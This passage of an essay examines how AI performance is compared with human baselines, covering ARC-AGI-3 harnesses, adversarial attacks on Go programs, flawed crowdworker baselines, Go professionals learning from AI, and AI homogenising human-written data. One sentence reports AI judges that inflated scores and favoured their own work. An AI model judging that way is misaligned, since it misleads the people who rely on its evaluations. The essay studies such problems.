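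OpenAI had already complained, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, that the standard harness discards a model's oldest messages once the conversation gets too long, so the model forgets what it has learned about a game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, replied that it is fair to use settings available to every customer but not a harness built for this particular test.

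The second harness seems fairer for a comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking five moves ago without writing it down. But some kinds of help would make the comparison unfair to people. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built a maze solver for one game. The human players had no code or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes that result to the model and its tools together.

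### Opponents who know the weak spot

Go programs have been far better than professional players for years, but people can beat some of the best ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a computer search for ways to defeat KataGo, a leading program. The search found one that a person can carry out without a computer's help. The attacker lets the program build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds it. The program fails to protect the ring before it is trapped, and so loses the game.

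One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at settings where top professionals normally lose. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He also beat that program after giving it a nine-stone head start, the kind a strong player gives a much weaker one.

KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then adapted the attack and won 56% of games against the retrained program, even when it searched very deeply before each move. They also found another attack, which gets the program to give away two stones.

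KataGo is clearly superhuman against opponents who play ordinary Go, but it may lose to someone who has studied its weakness, even if any professional could beat that person. A human champion who fell for the trick once would presumably recognize it the next time. So it matters whether a system will face opponents who are trying to make it fail. A program that screens payments for fraud will face them, while one that recommends moves to a student won't.

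### How researchers measured the people

A weak human baseline makes any AI look good. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), written before most of the systems in this section existed, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues checked claims that programs had surpassed people at understanding language. Programs beat the human baseline on six of the ten language tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known benchmark, and humans ranked eighth on its overall leaderboard.

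The people had worked under poor conditions. On one reading task, crowdworkers earned $3.60 an hour. On another, where the pay is unknown, people got 18% of simple true-or-false judgements wrong. For a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the researchers deliberately chose people who weren't dictionary experts and gave them no definitions.

The people and the programs also answered different sets of questions. On one yes-or-no test, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the total, and scored 89%. The best of the leading programs answered all of them and scored 92.4%. The human score, based on only 100 questions, has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the program's lead could be due to chance. Most tasks based the human score on the majority answer of several people, but the word-meaning task averaged individual scores, so the leaderboard's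 human row mixed group and individual performance.

Some of the official answers were wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that it is bad to wash your hair with it. In another question, "mass of the object" is marked correct but "the object's mass" is not. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that a program can learn patterns in the training data that lead it to such answers, while a person who reads carefully is marked wrong.

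They concluded that nobody had good evidence for superhuman language understanding, and that nobody had disproved it. The programs they discussed are long obsolete and the results of 2026 don't rest on SuperGLUE, but the habits they criticised have persisted. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the review of language-model tests that Branford and Kraft cite, counted 305 cases in which a paper gave no human baseline and 146 in which it gave one. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined 284 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged long texts. Many left out important details of their methods, which varied so much that it can be hard to tell whether two studies measured the same thing. Researchers increasingly use such judgements to check whether AI judges are reliable, so a careless human study can now distort many later ones.

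*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a voluntary standard for reporting chemistry and biology tests of AI models. Developers who follow it must report the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important difference between their test and the AI's. Developers without a baseline have to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

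### When the answer key is wrong

Better pay and equal conditions can't fix a test whose answer key contains human mistakes. Suppose doctors label 100 scans as showing a tumour or not, and get 90 right. A perfect system would disagree with the key on the other ten and score 90%.

| Test-taker | Scans really judged correctly | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100 | 90% |
| System right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the doctors' | 95 | 86% |
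| Another doctor with the same training as the labellers | 88 | 94% |
| System that has learned to copy the labellers exactly | 90 | 100% |

The other doctor in this example agrees with the key on 86 of the 90 correct labels and repeats eight of the ten mistakes, so she scores 94%. If her score is the human baseline, a perfect system, which scores 90%, is "below human level", and a system that matches the whole key, including its mistakes, is "superhuman". Any system that scores above 90% must share some of the labellers' errors.

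For yes-or-no questions, if a system is right with probability *a*, the key is right with probability *q* and their errors are unrelated, the expected score is

*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

With *q* at 0.9, each extra percentage point of real accuracy adds only 0.8 points to the score. This matters little for a system that is right 60% of the time and clearly improving, but much more among the most accurate systems, where a few wrong labels can decide which of two ranks first.

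The problem is more serious on some tests than on others. The LessWrong post on ARC-AGI-2 suggested that some of the benchmark's puzzles had several equally good answers, and predicted that no AI would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, so the prediction was narrowly wrong. Either few of the puzzles are ambiguous, or the system has become good at working out which answer the designers intended.

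GDPval has no answer key, and Patwardhan and colleagues say one of its advantages is that it has no upper limit, since stronger models can replace the human professionals as the standard of comparison. But people still grade the work. If graders disagreed only because of random mistakes, an agreement rate of 71% would mean that each grader picks the better work about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always slightly better than the professional's would then win about 82% of comparisons, not 100%. Graders would presumably notice a big improvement more reliably, if it was of a kind they could see.

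### Ability that people can't measure

David Manheim thinks this problem will get worse as systems improve. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, he imagines someone in 1970 who tests chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. This would have worked well for decades, because a program that made better moves would have got better grades. By the late 1990s it would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters liked were no longer always the ones that won. Grandmasters would have marked down the best moves of a program far stronger than any human.

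Chess programs can play one another, and the results show how much stronger one program is than another, even when no human can follow the games. Manheim says that programs took about a decade after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 to become wildly better than the best human, and that a grandmaster who only played against them might not have noticed the difference. But this kind of comparison needs a contest with a clear winner, and designing a school curriculum doesn't have one.

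Later outcomes can also show who was right. Suppose an AI reports cancer on ten scans that every radiologist considers clear. At first, all ten count as false alarms. If doctors can see cancer in seven of those patients a year later, the AI was right about at least those seven. But somebody has to go back and check, and Manheim doubts that anyone would bother.

Treatment decisions are harder to compare. If an AI recommends a drug that doctors believe is dangerous for a patient, they won't prescribe it, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the AI's plan or the doctors' plan would answer the question. But doctors would have to agree to give treatments they thought were wrong, and an ethics committee would probably object unless there were other reasons to trust the system.

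Proofs offer a third way around this problem, because people or programs can check them. If an AI validly proves a statement that nobody had managed to prove, that is good evidence of superhuman ability at that task.

Each method can also miss part of an ability. Manheim believes that self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, and accident counts can show this. But the cars keep to the speed limit, so the counts can't show whether they would still be safer at twice the speed. When an AI and the best students all get full marks in a mathematics contest, the result doesn't show whether the AI is slightly or vastly better than they are.

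His argument is about what people can find out, so it doesn't support a human ceiling. If anything, it implies that a system could surpass the best humans at some kinds of work without ever scoring above them.

### What a claim has to state

Saying that AI is "better than humans" means little without specifying which people, which tasks, which conditions and whose measure of quality. For example, in its strongest result on ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer moves than people on 96% of levels, but interpreting that figure requires these details.

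- **Which people?** The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the members of the public who completed it. People who got stuck don't count, and there were many of them. In the data that ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives for 25 of the games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The foundation had first used the second-best player on each level, but changed this because a lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could reach.
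- **Which tasks?** The games were new to the players, with fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize itself says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.
- **Which conditions?** Astra used the harness that preserves its reasoning. The people had one attempt at each game and were paid by the session, with a small bonus for finishing.
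- **Whose quality measure?** The foundation chose to count moves, because it wants to know how much experience a player needs in order to learn a game. On that measure Astra used about half as many moves per level as the median person. Someone who cared about the cost of each game would have hired the people.

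## When people, and the data they produce, improve

A human baseline describes particular people at a particular time. If people get better, an AI must perform better to beat them, and future systems may have better work to learn from. But people can improve in one sense and not in another.

Suppose Nadia, a tax adviser, answers 70% of clients' questions correctly in January and 80% in June. She has improved, but she is still worse than her colleague Tom, who gets 90% right. If she reached 80% by consulting a chatbot and still gets 70% without it, her answers have improved but her own skill has not. If everyone in her office consults the same chatbot, each adviser may be right more often, but they will tend to make the same mistakes, so they will find it harder to catch each other's.

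In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) distinguish AI that assists people from AI that teaches them. They compare AI that assists to a calculator, which makes people faster and more accurate at sums but may weaken their arithmetic. A model that learns from Nadia's answers gets the 80% whether AI assisted her or taught her, so data can improve without anyone learning anything.

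### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go is a good place to look for teaching, because players train with superhuman programs but compete without them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after her own move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. The score for each move is

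decision quality = 100 − (% chance of winning after KataGo's move − % chance after the player's move)

One way to measure the quality of a Go player's decision is to compare her move with the one the program KataGo would choose. If KataGo's move gives her a 55% chance of winning and her own gives her 52%, she scores 97 out of 100. Players' decision quality had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017.

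Players also began playing new sequences of moves earlier in the game. To measure this, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game, and subtracted its number from 60, so a game that became new at move 8 has a novelty score of 52. After the programs appeared, the decision quality of these new moves improved by about 1.1 points, and that of other moves by about 0.6. The new moves had been 0.6 points worse than the others, but were now only 0.1 points worse. Shin and colleagues suggest that novelty helped players improve, but leave open whether it was a cause.

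Choi and colleagues studied 1,242 professionals between 2015 and 2019 and found a similar improvement. Before players could use such a program, their moves lowered their chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points more than the program's moves would have. Afterwards, that gap shrank by about 30%. Players made fewer serious errors, and their worst mistake in a game lowered their chance of winning by 4 to 7 percentage points less than before. Young players gained more than older ones.

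These players seem to have improved on their own past play without a tool at hand. Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether they had only memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21, 99% of games had reached a position that had never occurred before, which a player couldn't have memorised.

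A competitive Go player disputes this in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, arguing that players memorise patterns for one corner or side rather than whole boards, and that these patterns hardly affect each other in the opening. In one of the writer's practice games, the whole-board position was new at move 7, but both players were still following memorised patterns at move 36. There are also often ten or more good moves in an opening, and professionals know most of them, so a move that differs from KataGo's top-ranked move may still come from memory.

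The same player points out that an earlier study by the same group found improvement only up to move 60, which is why the later study stops there. A full game lasts about 240 moves, and most of the important decisions come after move 60. On this reading, professionals have learned better openings but otherwise play no better than before. The study by Choi and colleagues can't be used to test this, since its 750,990 moves come to exactly 30 per game, presumably the first 30.

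The objection about memory seems right, and it undermines most of the tests. The claim that players have not improved at the later stages of the game is less secure, because decision quality is a poor measure there. As the critic notes, a player whose chance of winning is 10% can't make a move that lowers it by 15 percentage points. One side is often far ahead late in a game, so even a large improvement may hardly show. Measuring moves in points of territory would be fairer.

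In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked at the first 200 moves of professional games and found that play had changed well beyond the opening. They had KataGo predict who would own each part of the board at the end, then added a stone at random and noted which predictions shifted together. A position has high "tension" if many groups and contested areas depend on one another in this way. Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, then rose, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and settled at a higher level than before.

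The rise in tension in professionals' games is evidence of a different style but only weak evidence of better play. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, because beginners crowd their stones together and fight over everything. Cerioli and colleagues argue that professionals' tension comes instead from coordinating the whole board, as programs do. But players still make more errors as fights accumulate. The rise also began about eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when Go programs were improving but still much weaker than professionals.

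As for the group, the programs do not seem to have made professionals' openings more alike for long, or more varied. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, measured the variety of the first two moves in 118,348 games since 1600. If *p*ᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening *i*, the effective number of openings is

exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

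Variety here depends on how often each opening is played, so eight equally common openings count as eight, but they count as little more than one if nearly every game uses the same opening. Variety reached its low points in 1996 and 2012, before superhuman programs existed, and rose moderately when they arrived. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. This slowdown is compatible with the rise in novelty, since players can begin with familiar moves and play something new at move 8.

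Online chess may be different. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that the variety of openings across a whole platform falls as its players gain experience with AI analysis of their games.

### Keeping a discovery after the machine has gone

In Go, it is hard to tell whether people understood what they learned from the programs. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) investigates this question with a game. Players make ten moves through a network of links, each worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy is to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400. People rarely find it because they dislike losses, and in groups made up only of people, one player in 600 did.

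Fifteen other groups each started with five people and three programs that had learned the strategy by practising. Four generations of eight people followed. Each person could see the scores of five players from the previous generation, choose one to learn from and watch that player's moves. In nine of the fifteen groups, people in all four later generations used the strategy, though only the first of those generations could learn directly from a program.

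Every network was new, so players could not succeed by memorising moves. In each generation, about 30% to 50% of them also mentioned deliberately accepting losses in written descriptions of their strategy. These groups therefore did better than groups without a machine, and continued to do better after the machine was gone. However, the experimenters designed the game so that the strategy would be hard to find, easy to learn and clearly better. The strategy also fits in one sentence, whereas KataGo's reasons for a move at the centre of the board may be impossible to put into words.

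In a 2022 experiment, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, an algorithm improved people's performance at a similar task, but later generations lost the gain. People seemed to copy the algorithm's solutions less often than equally good solutions by other people.

### Support agents and short stories

Most people who use AI at work keep it open while they work, so studies usually measure the person and the tool together. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the study covered 5,179 agents and that newer and less skilled agents benefited most, while the most skilled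 got no significant help.

The assistant may have passed on the best agents' methods, which would be consistent with the evidence, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). If so, it would raise average performance without improving the best agents. Suppose half the agents are new and resolve two problems an hour, and the other half are experienced and resolve three. If the assistant raises the new agents to 2.6 and does nothing for the others, the average rises by 12%, from 2.5 to 2.8, and the best agents stay at three. A model that exactly imitated all the agents would score their average, so it would improve too, but the best agents would be no harder to beat.

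*Generative AI in Action* also describes a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI improved agents' exchanges with customers but didn't resolve more problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents. Whether the agents improved therefore depends on whether one measures how pleasant their conversations were or how many problems they solved.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found a similar levelling among writers, along with a drawback for the group. In the study, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A third of them worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Their ratings of "usefulness" measured roughly whether a story suited its readers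 and could become a publishable book.

| Compared with writers who had no AI | One idea available | Five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

A program scores similarity from 0 to 100 by turning each story into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The increases amount to about a tenth of the range among the unassisted stories, whose scores spanned only 8.1 points.

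Before writing, everyone had taken a common creativity test, which asked them to list ten words as different from each other as possible. People with low scores gained most from the AI's ideas, while high scorers gained almost nothing. With five ideas available, the low scorers' stories were about as good as the high scorers'. Readers rated the assisted writers' stories above those of comparable people without AI, but the assisted stories covered a narrower range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer does better by using AI but readers end up with less variety.

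Books show the reverse pattern. The typical book got worse, but readers as a group gained. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the books released in 2025 were written with AI help, compared with almost none in 2022. New releases on Amazon roughly tripled, and their average quality fell. But there were also more moderately good books, and economists estimate that this raised the value readers got from books, minus what they paid, by about 7%.

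### Developers who felt faster

People are also unreliable judges of whether they have improved. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster (*IACDM*, 2026).

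METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Effect of allowing AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 people | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 of the same people | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new people | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

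METR considers the new figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving her 15% overall. If she holds back two of those three, the trial will show a saving of only about 6%. METR therefore thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but it can't tell from the trial by how much.

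A programmer's refusal to work without AI suggests that she values it, and perhaps that she has become worse at working without it. One participant compared working without AI again to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Later figures suggest larger gains, but they are based on a different measure, the amount of code merged. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimates from this figure that AI more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and concise as before, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

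Faster individuals can also slow down their colleagues, who have to check more work. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted into May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. These figures come from a vendor and are not the result of an experiment. A large percentage increase in something rare may also matter less than a small one in something common. Still, the figures show why a team's results can't be inferred from the speed of its members.

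### Paying for better sources

Developers can get better data without waiting for people to improve, by paying people who are already better than most. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, these experts write example answers and rubrics, and explain their reasoning step by step. Companies that supply this work earn billions of dollars a year.

A lawyer who spends an hour writing a sample memo about ending a lease produces one training example. If she spends the hour on a rubric instead, such as one that gives a point for checking that no court has overruled the cases cited, a developer can use it to grade thousands of an AI model's attempts. Some of those attempts may be better than any memo she could write. But if the rubric contains a mistake, training will repeat it thousands of times.

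How much expert data should help depends on how ordinary people go wrong. Suppose 60% of ordinary writers answer a question correctly, the rest make scattered mistakes, and 90% of experts answer correctly. A model that imitates its writers exactly would be right 60% of the time if trained on the ordinary writers and 90% if trained on the experts. At a temperature near zero, the model would give the most common answer, which is correct in both groups, so the experts would add nothing. But if 70% of ordinary writers believe the same myth, a model trained on them will repeat it at a low temperature, while one trained on the experts will be right. Expert data should therefore help most where other people share a mistake or can't do the task at all.

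The amount developers spend shows that they expect a benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is. Some experiments suggest that better examples help. In an experiment by Yue and colleagues, a small model could solve more problems after imitating a stronger model's solutions, and Phi-1 outperformed much larger models after learning partly from textbook-style passages. But those examples came from other models, so neither case compares experts with ordinary people. Fortune also describes a glut of commissioned data that doesn't improve models, which is a reason not to assume there will be a benefit.

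A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with experts' answers and the other with ordinary people's. The test would also have to account for cost. If an expert charges ten times as much per answer, the fair comparison may be between a thousand answers from experts and ten thousand from ordinary people.

### Human data written with AI

As more people write with AI, more of the work that developers collect from people will have been produced with a model's help. If an expert pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged, the developer may be paying for something its own model could have written, but if she corrects a mistake in the answer, the correction is new information.

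People's work also becomes more alike when they use AI. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The ideas of people without AI were all unique, while 94% of the ideas people developed with ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine people independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another study, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. Someone using a chatbot may therefore have no reason to notice that their ideas resemble other people's.

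Shared mistakes harm training data more than shared names for toys do, because a majority vote works best when people's errors are independent. Suppose 101 people answer yes-or-no questions, and each is independently right 60% of the time. Then some of them start copying a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer and is right 80% of the time.

| People who copy the chatbot | Average person right | Majority right |
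|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 50 | 70% | 80% |
| All 101 | 80% | 80% |

Everyone who copies the chatbot becomes more accurate, but the group's majority vote becomes less accurate. When 50 people copy a wrong answer, all 51 others would have to be right to outvote them. The middle column is also the accuracy of a model that imitates these people exactly, and the last column is the accuracy of a model that always gives their most common answer. Training data from people who copy the chatbot therefore makes the first model more accurate and the second less accurate.

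People can also learn a machine's mistakes. Youngblood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had worked with a program that made systematic errors went on to make the same errors when they worked alone. In another experiment, researchers trained a program on the judgements of people who leaned slightly towards one answer, choosing it 53% of the time. The program chose it 65% of the time. New participants who worked with the program chose it 50% of the time at the start and 61% by the end. The bias did not grow in this way when people learned only from other people.

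Raters could also pass on a model's preferences. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study of programming in which AI judges gave inflated scores and preferred their own work. If a paid rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, a reward model trained on her choices may learn the chatbot's preferences instead of hers.

None of this is inevitable. Youngblood and colleagues point out that the studies of stories and toys pooled the work of people who never saw each other's ideas. Groups in which people and AI systems took turns building on one another's work did better than groups of only people or only AI systems, and kept more variety than the AI-only groups. In one experiment with stories, the AI systems kept introducing new material while the people maintained the characters and plot.

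Brinkmann and colleagues' players also ended up alike. By the last generation of the mixed groups, every player's chain of teachers led back to a program. The similarity did them no harm, because they could see the scores of the players they might learn from, and most chose the highest scorer. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a history essay has no score to go by, and the essay still has no score if a model is later trained on it.
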